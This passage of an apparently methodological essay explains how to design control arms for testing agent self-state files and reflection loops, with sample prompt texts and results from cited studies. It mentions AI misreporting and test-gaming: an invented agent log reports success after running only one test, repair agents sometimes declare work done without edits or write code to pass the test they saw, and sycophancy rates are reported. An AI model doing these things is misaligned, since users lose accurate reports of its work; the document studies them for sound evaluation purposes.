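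A 400-token self-state is far shorter than this, so length alone probably explains little of its effect. But self-states grow, and OpenClaw's default limit allows roughly 15,000 tokens. If an agent gets worse over forty episodes, the longer prompt might be the only cause.

A neutral text with the same number of tokens controls for length. *RoutePrism* (2026), which tests whether the order in which software builds a memory affects later answers, padded the memory field until each pair of prompts had the same token count. Another run added shared text before and after the memory so that the question also started at the same position. The answers still differed, but whether they became more correct depended on which answers were sampled.

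Padding can have effects of its own. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) replaced the reasoning inside a persuasive message with meaningless padding of the same length, and the message generally became more persuasive as the padding grew from 20 tokens to 1,000. Irrelevant content can be worse. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced the facts in an agent's digest of its state with invented ones from an unrelated setting, keeping the digest's format, position and length. The agent looked things up more often in all 20 runs, and 18% more often than an agent with no digest. It may have been checking the digest because it didn't fit what the agent could see.

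A placebo memory about houseplants had less effect than the invented digest. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used the placebo when measuring how stored memories affect which news outlets models cite. Across six models, it produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes. For citations of left-leaning outlets, the estimate was −2.7 percentage points with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 2.0, so a modest effect remains possible. One model, Fable, cited right-leaning outlets 20 points more often, but with six models and five outcomes, one such result in thirty comparisons could be a false positive. Houseplants are plainly unrelated to the news, whereas the invented digest looked like information about the agent's current task. A neutral text should cover an obviously separate subject and shouldn't look like a record of the current task.

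Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, shows how much a control prompt of the same length can change a conclusion. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which the person asking was at fault, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it suggested no fault at all. Adding the students' real conversations to the prompt raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 12 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 in Llama 4 Scout. Unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length raised it by 9 and 15 points, so without this control the whole rise would have looked like a response to the user.

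Length may not be the only reason for the 9 and 15 points, because the unrelated conversations also contained a chatbot's replies, which a model could imitate. Jain and colleagues excluded 55% of the unrelated conversations for Llama 4 Scout because the model responded to them with nonsense.

Adding memories doesn't isolate the effect of length either. *PersistBench* (2026) gives a model a stored profile containing a user's false beliefs or strong opinions, then asks questions that call for objective answers. An extension of this benchmark doubled each profile by adding one new memory for every published one. The experimenter rejected additions that repeated or contradicted the profile, or that might cause sycophancy. On 200 questions, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate fell from 58% to 50%. Length is only one possible reason, since the new memories also added content and changed the positions of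 the old ones.

The same problem can affect scoring. When a second model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored the answers in this experiment, the experimenter always showed it the doubled profile so that only the answers differed between arms. The drawback was that Kimi sometimes judged an answer against memories that GPT-5.2 had never received.

### Place in the prompt

Most providers let developers put text in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which companies train their models to treat as standing instructions. A self-state often goes there, so its effect could come from the system prompt's status or from the order in which the model receives the text.

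The position of text relative to the question seems to affect a model's answers more than whether the text is in the system prompt or the user's message. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether misleading text could make a language model abandon correct answers. A bare assertion caused the most errors right before the answer, while an argument caused the most before the question. Moving the text between the system prompt and the user's message changed the error rate by only a few points if its position relative to the question stayed the same. Many comparisons of the two channels also move the text from one side of the question to the other, so they mainly measure the effect of position.

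Even a difference of a few percentage points can matter, and its direction is hard to predict. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same 160 rules ahead of an essay task, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Compared with the system prompt, the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash and made no clear difference in Sonnet 5. In *Position is Power* (2025), demographic information influenced resource-allocation decisions more when it was in the system prompt, particularly in larger models.

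To control for position, the experimenter puts the control text where the self-state would go and keeps everything else in the same order. The software can drop a persona partway through a session, as it did with Paul, so the experimenter saves the assembled prompts to check that each text was included in the right place.

### Headings and format

Formatting can change a model's answers even when the wording stays the same. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates example questions in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For each of three open models, the gap between the best and worst scores was between 18.3 and 29.4 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 79% with an at sign and 33% with a question mark. But its average was 69% with a standard deviation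 of 9 points, so the 33% was an outlier and most separators made much less difference. *PromptPrism* (2025), however, found no statistically significant difference between separators.

Some of this sensitivity comes from scoring. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models the same questions in five formats. The gap in average accuracy between the best and worst formats was 2 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. When the prompt asked for strict JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually began with a code marker instead, and the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which may have cut off answers in the format that asked for reasoning first. A self-state written in JSON could cause a similar failure if it led the agent to reply in JSON to a program that expected plain text.

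A template can also make an agent look more consistent. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, had models sort information into facts, assumptions and emotions before making a decision, and their repeated answers became more similar in meaning. A sham version, which kept the structural demands but not these categories, produced about 45% of the improvement. If an agent becomes more consistent after receiving an organised identity file, the experimenter should therefore test the same template with irrelevant content.

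### Structure and length in "Identity as Attractor"

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) applied unusually thorough controls of this kind to the identity document of a persistent agent called YAR. Llama 3.1 8B processed the original document, seven handwritten paraphrases and seven documents describing other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Vasilenko recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, and averaged them over each document. At the deepest layer tested, the average distance between versions of the YAR document was 0.0070, compared with 0.0221 between those versions and the other agents' documents.

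Vasilenko controlled for length by keeping the documents within 15% of the original's 1,631 tokens. To control for structure, Vasilenko wrote three more documents that each described a different agent but kept YAR's eleven headings, command vocabulary and almost exact length. Their average distance from the YAR versions was 0.0182. Vasilenko attributes about 15% of the effect to structure, but these figures imply that matching the structure closed about a quarter of the gap. Matching it closed almost none of the gap at the corresponding layer of a second model, Gemma 2 9B.

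In a separate test, Vasilenko compared a five-sentence summary of the document with 30 random excerpts of the same length. The summary produced activations closer to the full document's than any excerpt did, so its meaning mattered as well as its length.

These are measurements of activations, not behaviour. Paraphrases of a financial analyst's document also clustered together, so the result largely reflects how models represent texts with the same meaning. The separation also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last position in each document, from which the model computes the next token. In a small exploratory test of behaviour, Llama answered five questions about memory, priorities and ways of working. Its answers, scored by keywords, averaged 1.40 out of 5 without the document and 2.00 with it. That test had no arm with another agent's document, so its result isn't controlled for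 structure or length. The structurally matched documents are still a good model for a control arm in an experiment that measures actions.

### Instructions written as self-description

A self-description such as "I am careful with shared code" can work as an instruction. An observer might then conclude that the agent became cautious through experience, when the model is only following the text.

The *PersistBench* extension tested an instruction telling GPT-5.2 to use memories only when directly relevant and not to treat remembered beliefs as facts. The instruction reduced sycophancy from 58% to 41.5% with the published profiles, and from 50% to 31.5% with the doubled ones. The reduction was 2 percentage points larger with the doubled profiles, but the 97.5% range ran from −7.5 to +12, so it's unclear whether profile size affects the reduction. The instruction may also have made the model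 fail to use relevant personal information more often. With the doubled profiles, this happened on 24% of a separate set of questions, compared with 21% without the instruction. Since a written instruction can change a rate by 16.5 points, a change of that size with a self-state isn't by itself evidence of learning.

Software can add an instruction of this kind around the stored text. In the study by Jain and colleagues, short memory profiles raised sycophancy by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 in Claude Sonnet 4, far more than the full conversations did. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information about the user. The increase could also come from condensing the conversation, which may make the user's opinions more prominent. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared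 three memory systems with plain chat history and found that the memory-extraction step substantially increased sycophancy. Testing the instruction with an irrelevant profile, and the profile without the instruction, would help separate these explanations.

The control for a self-state file is one fixed line that gives the same advice, surrounded by enough neutral text to match the file's length. If "Ask before changing code that more than one module uses" makes the model ask as often as the whole file does, the rest of the file adds nothing detectable on that probe. The reflection loop may still have been useful for finding the advice.

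The line also has to match the strength of the self-state's advice. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, using an assertive tone and naming an authority each added 10 to 27 percentage points to the error rate. A self-state may also repeat its advice in several places, which makes a single line a weaker form of the same instruction. The experimenter could add an arm that repeats the line as often as the self-state repeats the advice.

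### Facts that any model could use

The weather agent's file might record that three modules call the same rounding function. That is a good reason to ask before changing the function, even if the agent has never broken anything. In the worst case, the file contains the answer to the probe.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured how much a memory's benefit depends on whether it contains the content a task needs. In 135 cases where a stored memory was relevant to the task, the experiment kept only the end of its text, cut to the length of a summary. The shortened memory raised the study's utility score by 0.31 when it still contained the needed content, and changed it by −0.01 when it didn't. The complete memory raised the score by similar amounts in these two groups, 0.33 and 0.35, so the cases that kept the content were not simply easier. This is good evidence that the benefit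 came from the information rather than the presence of a memory.

The control for a self-state is the same content rewritten as impersonal notes. The notes keep every fact and piece of advice but remove references to the agent, so "I found that the station records missing rainfall as -99" becomes "The station records missing rainfall as -99". If the two versions produce the same behaviour, presenting the information as the agent's own had no detectable effect, but this wouldn't count against the benefit claim.

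Before running any arm, the experimenter should search the self-state for answers to the probes. A leaked answer would also appear in the impersonal notes, so the two arms would agree whether or not the agent can apply a lesson to a new case.

### An invitation to continue a character

Models learn from diaries, novels and conversations, in which a careful character tends to stay careful. A first-person file that describes a past may lead the model to continue that character, whoever wrote the file. The model would then behave consistently because the prompt describes a consistent person, and an invented biography could have the same effect as a real one.

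There are few direct measurements of this effect. *Position Matters More Than Channel* comes close. It put a worked answer back into the prompt, then tried to mislead the model. The answer protected the model both when the prompt presented it as the model's own and when the prompt quoted it as someone else's, so the ownership label seems to have mattered little. But a worked answer to an exam question has less personality than an identity file, so the result might not carry over to identity files.

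The control keeps the self-state word for word but introduces it as another agent's record. If the model's output contains questions less often under that label, part of the original effect depended on presenting the record as the model's own. The model might also treat another agent's record as less reliable or as irrelevant. The experimenter can reduce these problems, but not remove them, by describing the other agent as the previous maintainer of the same library and telling the model in both arms to use the record where it helps.

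### Copying earlier output

A self-state contains text the model wrote earlier, and models tend to repeat patterns in their prompts, as the agents in *Experience Rot* repeated their old calls. Someone who saw only the successful cases might mistake this copying for a stable way of working.

Copying can preserve mistakes as well as correct answers. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, returning a worked answer made a correct answer harder to overturn, but it also stopped a bare note from correcting a wrong one. Lee and Park gave models a structured record of their previous decision and measured how often they changed it. For the newer models, the average rate fell from 38.5% without the record to 6.9% with it. Individual models ranged from almost never changing to changing about 85% of the time, so copying has to be measured on the model under test.

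Paraphrasing the self-state changes its wording but keeps its meaning. If the behaviour persists, the model wasn't just repeating phrases, though it could still be repeating the decisions the text describes. Vasilenko wrote the YAR paraphrases by hand because paraphrases from one model might share that model's style. Handwritten paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, so someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should check them against the original.

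The swapped-state control keeps the first-person voice, the headings and the account of past work, but removes this agent's own decisions. *SRPO* (2026) used a related design to test a method that trains models with written reflections. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 73.3% with reflections on the matching problems, 66.5% with equally long reflections from unrelated problems and 65.8% with none. Reflective text of the right length was evidently not enough to produce the full gain. But the unrelated reflections were also less useful, so the comparison can't show that a model benefits more from its own reflections than from someone else's on the same problem.

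For that reason, the other agent should start from the same initial file and do the same kind of work. The experimenter also needs files from several such agents, because any one file may happen to contain advice about asking.

### Four arms for one self-state

The following example tests whether the weather agent asks before it changes shared code. All four arms use the same frame:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
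  You can read and edit files and run commands in this folder.
  The project context below dates from before this task.

PROJECT CONTEXT
  (one of the four texts)

TASK
  Wind speeds in the monthly report are sometimes one unit too high.
  Change the rounding.
```

Each text is roughly 400 tokens long. Before a real run, the experimenter should count them with the tested model's own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, and adjust them to match. The first arm receives the agent's self-state:

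```
Identity
  I look after the tests of a weather-data library. I have done this
  since episode 1, and I want its users to be able to trust the numbers.
  I am careful with code that other people depend on. When a
  specification is unclear, I ask before I change anything.
```

Past work
  Episode 11: I changed the date parser to accept two-digit years. Three
  tests broke, because the rainfall module also uses the parser. I
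  reverted the change and told the user what had happened.
  Episode 13: I asked which time zone to use. The user answered that all
  times should be in UTC.
  Episode 14: The rainfall test failed on the March data. I found that
  the station records missing rainfall as -99, and I now leave those
  entries out of the average.
  Episode 17: I moved the rounding function into a shared file. The wind,
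  rainfall and temperature modules all call it.
  Episode 19: I reported success after running only the new test. The
  user found a failure in another module an hour later.
  Episode 22: I spent most of a session on a failure that came from an
  old copy of the station list. I now check the date of that file first.

Lessons
  I ask before I change code that more than one module uses.
  I run all the tests before I report success, not only the new one.
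  I filter out -99 before I average rainfall.
  I store times in UTC and convert them only for display.
  I check that the station list is current before I look for a fault in
  the code.
  I write down why I made a change, because I will not remember it in
  the next session.
```

The impersonal-notes arm keeps the facts and advice:

```
Project
  These notes cover the tests of a weather-data library, going back to
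  the first session. The library's users need to trust its numbers, and
  other people depend on much of the code, so it needs care. When a
  specification is unclear, a question should come before any change.
```

A change that let the date parser accept two-digit years broke three tests, because the rainfall module also uses the parser. The next commit reversed the change, and the user knows what happened (item 11). When asked which time zone to use, the user said all times should be in UTC (item 13). The rainfall test failed on the March data. The station records missing rainfall as -99, and the average now leaves those entries out (item 14). The rounding function is now in a shared file, and the wind, rainfall and temperature modules all call it (item 17). Success was reported after only the new test had been run, and an hour later the user found a failure in another module (item 19).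 An old copy of the station list caused a failure that took up most of a session, so the date of that file is the first thing to check (item 22).

Practice
  Ask before changing code that more than one module uses.
  Run all the tests before reporting success, not only the new one.
  Filter out -99 before averaging rainfall.
  Store times in UTC and convert them only for display.
  Check that the station list is current before looking for a fault in
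  the code.
  Write down the reason for each change, because the next session will
  start without any memory of it.
```

The swapped-state arm receives the file of an agent that maintains a different library:

```
Identity
  I have looked after the tests for a train-timetable library since
  episode 1. I want its users to catch their trains. I am patient with
  intermittent faults. When a test is slow, I look for the cause before
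  I split it.
```

Past work
  Episode 10: I deleted a test that seemed to repeat another. It was the
  only one that covered leap years, so I restored it and added a comment
  explaining its purpose.
  Episode 12: I asked how to treat trains that run past midnight. The
  user said they belong to the day they set out.
  Episode 15: The holiday test failed on the December data. I found that
  the operator gives cancelled trains a blank platform, and I now leave
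  those trains out of the count.
  Episode 16: I put the list of stations into one file. Before that, four
  tests each had a separate copy.
  Episode 20: I blamed the network for a test that failed at random. The
  user found that two tests were writing to the same folder.
  Episode 21: I spent most of a session on a slow test that loaded the
  whole year. I now load one week unless the test needs more.

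Lessons
  I find out what a test covers before I delete it.
  I give each test its own folder, so that they cannot interfere.
  I leave out trains with a blank platform when I count.
  I assign each train to the day on which it sets out.
  I run a test that fails at random twenty times before I decide what
  causes it.
  I keep the test data small, because I will have to load it again in
  every session.
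```

The neutral-text arm has the same layout and no agent, advice or software:

```
Setting
  The pottery museum stands beside the harbour in a former customs house.
  It has nine rooms on two floors, and the largest faces the water. The
  walls are pale stone and the roof is slate. A row of lime trees stands
  between the building and the road.
```

In Year 11, the museum filled the two rooms nearest the entrance with blue tiles from three towns, the oldest of which had a pattern of ships and fish. The Year 13 exhibition was of kitchen jars, mostly from farms in the north of the region. In Year 14, the long room held forty painted plates. The painter used a green that contains copper, and each plate has a brown band round the edge. The museum showed roof ornaments in Year 17, mostly dragons, birds and flowers. In Year 19, the main room held one large stove with white panels on the front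 and yellow ones on either side of the door. The Year 22 exhibition paired bowls from the coast with bowls from the hills. The coastal bowls are wider and have a foot of unglazed clay.

Rooms
  The first room has grey walls and two tall windows.
  The second room holds the smaller jars, with their lids on a shelf.
  The third room has a display of wooden spoons.
  The fourth room has tiles on the floor and a painted ceiling.
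  The fifth room contains a long table and a map of the harbour as it
  was in 1850.
  The sixth room is the quietest, because its windows face the garden
  and not the road.
```

The other controls require small edits. For the fixed-instruction arm, the experimenter replaces the last entry about the museum's rooms with "Ask before changing code that more than one module uses" and adjusts other text to keep the token count the same. For the other-agent label, the experimenter keeps the self-state but changes the second line of the instructions to say that the context is the previous maintainer's record.

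In an invented example, the model asks in 60% of runs with its own file, 58% with the impersonal notes, 55% with the fixed instruction, 38% with the swapped state and 35% with the neutral text. The advice would then explain most of the effect, and the agent's first-person voice very little. If the fixed instruction had produced only 37% while the notes still produced 58%, the facts about shared code would be the better explanation, although the advice and facts might work only in combination.

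Each of these texts differs from the self-state in more than one respect. The notes resemble official documentation, which may give them more authority than an agent's diary. The museum text is so out of place that the model might produce a question about its purpose, which a careless scoring rule would count as a question about the code. The swapped state removes useful facts along with the agent's own past, and if an experimenter edits those facts back in, the file is no longer one that another agent wrote. Length is also hard to match. Mehta padded prompts to the same number of characters, but the token counts for the same question still differed between formats by a median of 4.1%. A difference from several imperfect controls is more convincing than a difference from only one, provided the controls have different faults.

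| Confound | False conclusion | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added length | The agent's experience changed its performance | Neutral text with the same token count | No text is wholly neutral, and padding can itself change behaviour |
| Place in the prompt | The content of the self-state is unusually influential | Control text in the same slot and order | Irrelevant text may seem stranger in a system prompt than elsewhere |
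| Headings and format | The agent has a steadier character | The same template with irrelevant content | Headings such as "Lessons" have meaning, and changing them changes the template |
| Disguised instruction | The agent learned to be careful | One fixed line with the same advice, inside neutral text | One line may be weaker than advice repeated through a file |
| Useful facts or leaked answers | A sense of its own past improved the agent's work | The same facts and advice as impersonal notes | Notes may carry more authority, and they preserve any leaked answer |
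| Invitation to continue a character | The agent has kept its own identity | The same text, introduced as another agent's | The model may trust or use another agent's record less |
| Copying earlier output | The agent holds to its commitments | A paraphrase, or a self-state from another agent | A paraphrase keeps the old decisions, and a swap also removes relevant facts |

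## Testing the reflection loop against a plain retry

A reflection loop also gives the agent more attempts, more computation, knowledge of its failures, and usually outside feedback, such as a test result. Any of these might turn a failure into a success without the reflection.

### What another attempt achieves on its own

How often a plain retry succeeds depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose half of the weather agent's tasks are easy, with an 80% chance of success at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent solves 45% of them the first time. If q is the chance of success on a task and E is the average over all tasks, an independent second attempt at the failed ones succeeds with probability

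P( success | earlier failure ) = E[ q(1 − q) ] / E[ 1 − q ]

which is 0.125 / 0.55, or about 23%. An experimenter who added a reflection after each failure and then saw 23% of the failed tasks succeed would have no evidence that the reflections helped. Comparing the 23% with the original 45% would mislead in the other direction. Most of the failures are hard tasks, so the reflections would seem to do harm. The right comparison is a plain retry of the same failures.

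Reflexion's best-known result, from 2023, came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that check the code. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. These two figures don't separate the effect of the critiques from that of the extra attempts and model calls that came with them. Shinn's group did compare Reflexion with repeated attempts in some experiments, including one on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a request. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the group reported no significant gain over an agent without reflection, and stopped after four attempts because the success rate wasn't improving.

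*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models corrected their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback. The models tested are now several generations old, but experiments still have to control the number of attempts and the source of feedback.

Outside feedback can also enter through the stopping rule. If the software allows another attempt only after an answer fails a hidden test, the agent can never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Both arms therefore need the same rule, and the result applies only where such a test is available.

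### Five versions of the next attempt

To find out which part of a reflection loop helps, the experimenter takes one failed attempt and repeats the task several times from the same starting point, giving the model different information about that failure each time.

| Arm | What the next attempt receives about the failure | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | Nothing | (the reference for the other arms) | |
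| Notice-only | A statement that an earlier attempt failed | Plain retry | The news of failure |
| Transcript | The notice and a record of the attempt | Notice-only | The details of what happened |
| Self-written lesson | The notice and the model's conclusions from that record | Transcript | Replacing the record with the model's summary |
| Extracted error signals | The notice and test output selected by a program | Self-written lesson | The program's selection instead of the model's diagnosis |

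In an invented example, the weather agent fails to repair a test of April's average rainfall. It divides the total by all 30 days, although the station sent no reading on two of them. The plain retry receives the original prompt unchanged, and the other arms receive it with one of these additions:

```
NOTICE-ONLY
  An earlier attempt at this task failed. The folder has been reset.

The transcript records a failed earlier attempt at the task, after which the folder was reset. In that attempt, the model opened `rainfall.py` and changed the divisor from 31 to 30. It then ran `test_april_mean`, which failed because it expected 2.10 and got 1.96. The model then reported that the work was finished.

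SELF-WRITTEN LESSON
  An earlier attempt at this task failed. The folder has been reset.
  Lesson: the length of the month was not the whole cause. Look for
  missing days in the April file before changing the average again.

EXTRACTED ERROR SIGNALS
  An earlier attempt at this task failed. The folder has been reset.
  Failing test: test_april_mean
  Error: expected 2.10, got 1.96
  Files changed: rainfall.py
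```

The model has to write the lesson from the same record that the transcript arm receives. Otherwise, comparing the lesson with the transcript would also measure a difference in information. The software must restore the working folder before every retry, or the plain retry would start with the copy of rainfall.py edited during the failed attempt.

### Six attempts with and without reflection

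Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retry on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. All arms shared the first attempt at each task, so no arm could benefit from a lucky start and all had to recover from the same failures. If the first attempt failed, the software reset the environment and each arm made up to five more attempts, stopping at the first success.

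The table gives the share of tasks solved within six attempts, for 640 MiniWoB cases and 100 WebShop requests per model. The last column is calculated from the average token counts Bai and colleagues report.

| Environment and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) | Reflexion's tokens relative to plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to 4.1) | 1.2 times |
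| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to 8.1) | 1.7 times |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.8) | 1.5 times |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to 12) | 3.1 times |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (8 to 25) | 3.6 times |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to 4) | 2.1 times |

Reflexion beat plain retry in four of the six settings and fell below it in two, both with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The interval for the difference excludes zero only for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where Reflexion recovered 27 of the 72 requests that had failed on the first attempt and plain retry recovered 11. The intervals account for uncertainty about the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, so a second run could reverse some of the smaller differences. The results are good evidence that reflection helped GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, but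 they don't establish that it harmed GLM-4.7-FlashX.

The way an agent keeps its notes also seems to matter. Bai and colleagues adapted two newer methods to learn from failures on a single task. ACE, which adds entries to a playbook, did better than plain retry in five settings, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in three of them. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting one sheet of notes, did worse than plain retry in four settings, and clearly so in two of them.

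### Matching computation as well as attempts

Bai and colleagues gave every arm the same number of attempts, but the attempts differed in length. Based on their averages, an agent using DeepSeek on WebShop took about 8.2 steps per attempt with Reflexion and 4.9 without. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 6.2 and 3.6. Some of Reflexion's gain may therefore have come from browsing longer before buying. The reflections may have usefully encouraged this, but a fixed instruction to inspect more products might have done the same. Taking more steps wasn't enough by itself to improve results, because GLM also took more steps with Reflexion but solved slightly fewer requests.

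With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, plain retry used about 57,000 fewer tokens per request than Reflexion. At its average token use per attempt, that would have allowed roughly 18 more attempts at each unsolved request. Five retries had raised its success rate from 28% to 39%. Further retries would probably each solve fewer requests, because the remaining ones are harder, so it's unclear whether they would have closed the 16-point gap with Reflexion.

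Having the model in the plain-retry arm write a reflection, then discarding it, would match the number of calls but wouldn't make the test fairer. By the replay argument, a discarded reflection cannot affect the next attempt, so the arm would still be a plain retry that uses more computation. The extra computation has to go into something that can help, such as more attempts or longer reasoning before each action.

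To test whether reflection is a better use of money or tokens than plain retry, the experimenter gives both arms the same budget and lets plain retry make as many attempts as the budget allows. To test whether the lesson's content has an effect, it is better to give both arms the same number of attempts and the same limits on steps. Recording success and the tokens used so far after every attempt lets a reader make either comparison.

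### Controlling how often the agent reads its reflections

Another way to isolate the effect of reflections is to keep the model writing them but vary how often it reads them. Bai and colleagues did this with what they call a replay gate. After each failure, the model adds a reflection to the store. Before the next attempt, the software leaves the stored reflections out of the prompt with probability ε. They remain in the store, so they can appear in later prompts.

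The experiment used GPT-4o-mini on 134 AlfWorld tasks, which take place in a text simulation of a household, and on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. The agent had six attempts at each AlfWorld task and five at each question. The experiment reused ordinary runs with full Reflexion and with no memory as the two extremes.

| Probability of leaving the reflections out (ε) | AlfWorld tasks solved | HotPotQA questions solved |
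|---|---|---|
| 0 (always shown) | 76.1% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 77.6% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 76.1% | 46% |
| 1 (never shown) | 74.6% | 50% |

On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1% of the tasks by the third attempt, compared with 67.2% for the agent without reflections. It solved no more tasks after that, while the agent without reflections reached 74.6%. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led by one or two points at the second, third and fourth attempts, but trailed by one point by the fifth. An experiment that stopped after three attempts would have shown a larger benefit from reflection than one that allowed six.

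Bai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between using what the agent has learned and trying something new. The statistical support is weak. Averaged over all six attempts, AlfWorld success was 7.1 points higher with ε at 0.25 than with no reflections (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3). After the last attempt, the difference was 6.7 points, but the interval included zero (−2.2 to 15.7). The interval for the one-point difference on HotPotQA also included zero (−5 to 3).

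The agent with all its reflections solved 15 AlfWorld tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other agent solved. This could be because reflection and plain retries suit different failures, or it could be chance, since two sets of plain retries would also solve somewhat different tasks. A second set of plain retries would be needed to measure how much they differ by chance.

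The gate gives clearer evidence that reflections change what the agent does. In the three intermediate conditions, the agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in an estimated 10.9% of later AlfWorld attempts when it saw its reflections and 37.6% when it did not. On HotPotQA, the rates were 4.9% and 20.0%. No exact repeat succeeded in either environment. But only 19.5% of the changed sequences succeeded on AlfWorld and 6.0% on HotPotQA, so the agent usually failed even when it changed its actions.

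### A repair agent with all five arms

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran all five arms in the table on 75 real bugs from public Python projects. Each bug had tests that fail on the faulty code and pass after the official fix. The agent, which used GPT-5.4 mini, received the public description of the bug and the output of one test run. It could give up to eight responses, each of which ran a command, ran the tests or declared the task done.

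Six first attempts at each bug produced 181 failures across 52 bugs. The researchers retried every failure once in each arm, always starting from the original code. They built the transcript and the lesson from the same shortened record. They also added an arm with both the lesson and the error signals, and ran a notice-only arm after the main experiment.

| Arm | Retries that passed the bug's tests | Difference from plain retry in points (95% interval) | Passed without breaking other tests |
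|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 29.8% | | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to 18.9) | 33.1% |
| Self-written lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to 17.4) | 35.6% |
| Extracted error signals | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to 12.8) | 30.4% |
| Lesson and error signals | 39.8% | +9.9 (1.5 to 19.1) | 30.9% |

Every kind of memory did better than plain retry, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The data are consistent with either a useful gain or almost none. Sampling more bugs would narrow the confidence intervals more than repeating the same failures, because outcomes for the same failure are strongly correlated.

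After interruptions, Ye and colleagues looked at the first 46 bugs and found that the transcript raised the success rate by 18.6 points, a significant result. If they had stopped there, they could have made a much stronger claim, but they completed the planned set. On the other 29 bugs, the transcript lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

For this agent, writing a lesson had no clear advantage over supplying the transcript. The share of bugs repaired was 1.7 points lower with the lesson (interval −8.7 to 4.9). With the larger GPT-5.4, which left only 85 failures, it was 3.5 points lower (interval −14.1 to 8.2). A plain retry with the smaller model cost about 2.1 cents. The transcript added 0.4 cents and the lesson 0.9 cents, including the call that wrote it.

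#### The news of failure

Memory seemed to make the agent less likely to give up early. The agent never edited a source file in 30.9% of plain retries. With the transcript, this fell to 13.8%, mainly because the agent less often declared the task done without changing anything. All the memory arms began with a notice that an earlier attempt had failed, and the notice alone might have caused the drop.

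Ye and colleagues tested that explanation by running new retries with only the notice, along with new plain, transcript and lesson retries. An infrastructure error ended the smaller model's run early, leaving 156 of its 181 failures for analysis.

| Model | Plain retry | Notice-only | Transcript | Self-written lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, 156 failures | 28% | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, 85 failures | 48% | 41% | 58% | 47% |

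The notice had no significant effect on success or on whether the agent edited a file. It changed the smaller model's success rate by +3.2 points (95% interval −5.0 to 11.9) and the larger model's by −7.1 (−19.7 to 5.2). Success rates were higher with the transcript than with the notice, by 12.2 points for the smaller model (4.2 to 20.0) and 16.5 for the larger (0 to 33). After correction, the smaller model's gain was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of success and editing. With the lesson, both models' success rates were about 6 points higher than with the notice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

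These results make it unlikely that the transcript helps only by showing that an attempt failed, but they are less favourable to reflection. The lesson was 7.1 points ahead of plain retry in the earlier run with GPT-5.4 and about a point behind in this run on the same failures, which shows how much such estimates can vary between runs.

#### Passing the visible tests

A repair might pass the bug's own tests but break something else, so Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini's successful repairs against each project's full test suite. Few repairs from plain retries (3 of 54) or retries with a lesson (3 of 67) failed tests that the official fix passes. Such failures were more common after retries with the transcript (11 of 71), the error signals (9 of 64), or both the lesson and the error signals (16 of 72).

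When the researchers counted only repairs that passed the full suite, the lesson moved slightly ahead of the transcript, and the gain from combining the lesson with the error signals fell from 9.9 points to 2.8. One possible reason is that an agent shown how the last repair failed writes code to satisfy the test it failed. The researchers planned this full-suite check only after seeing the main results, and the counts are small. Some of the broken tests concerned only code formatting or timing, and excluding them weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it. An experimenter using error signals should still score the agent on tests whose output it has never seen.

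### Lessons that preserve the mistake

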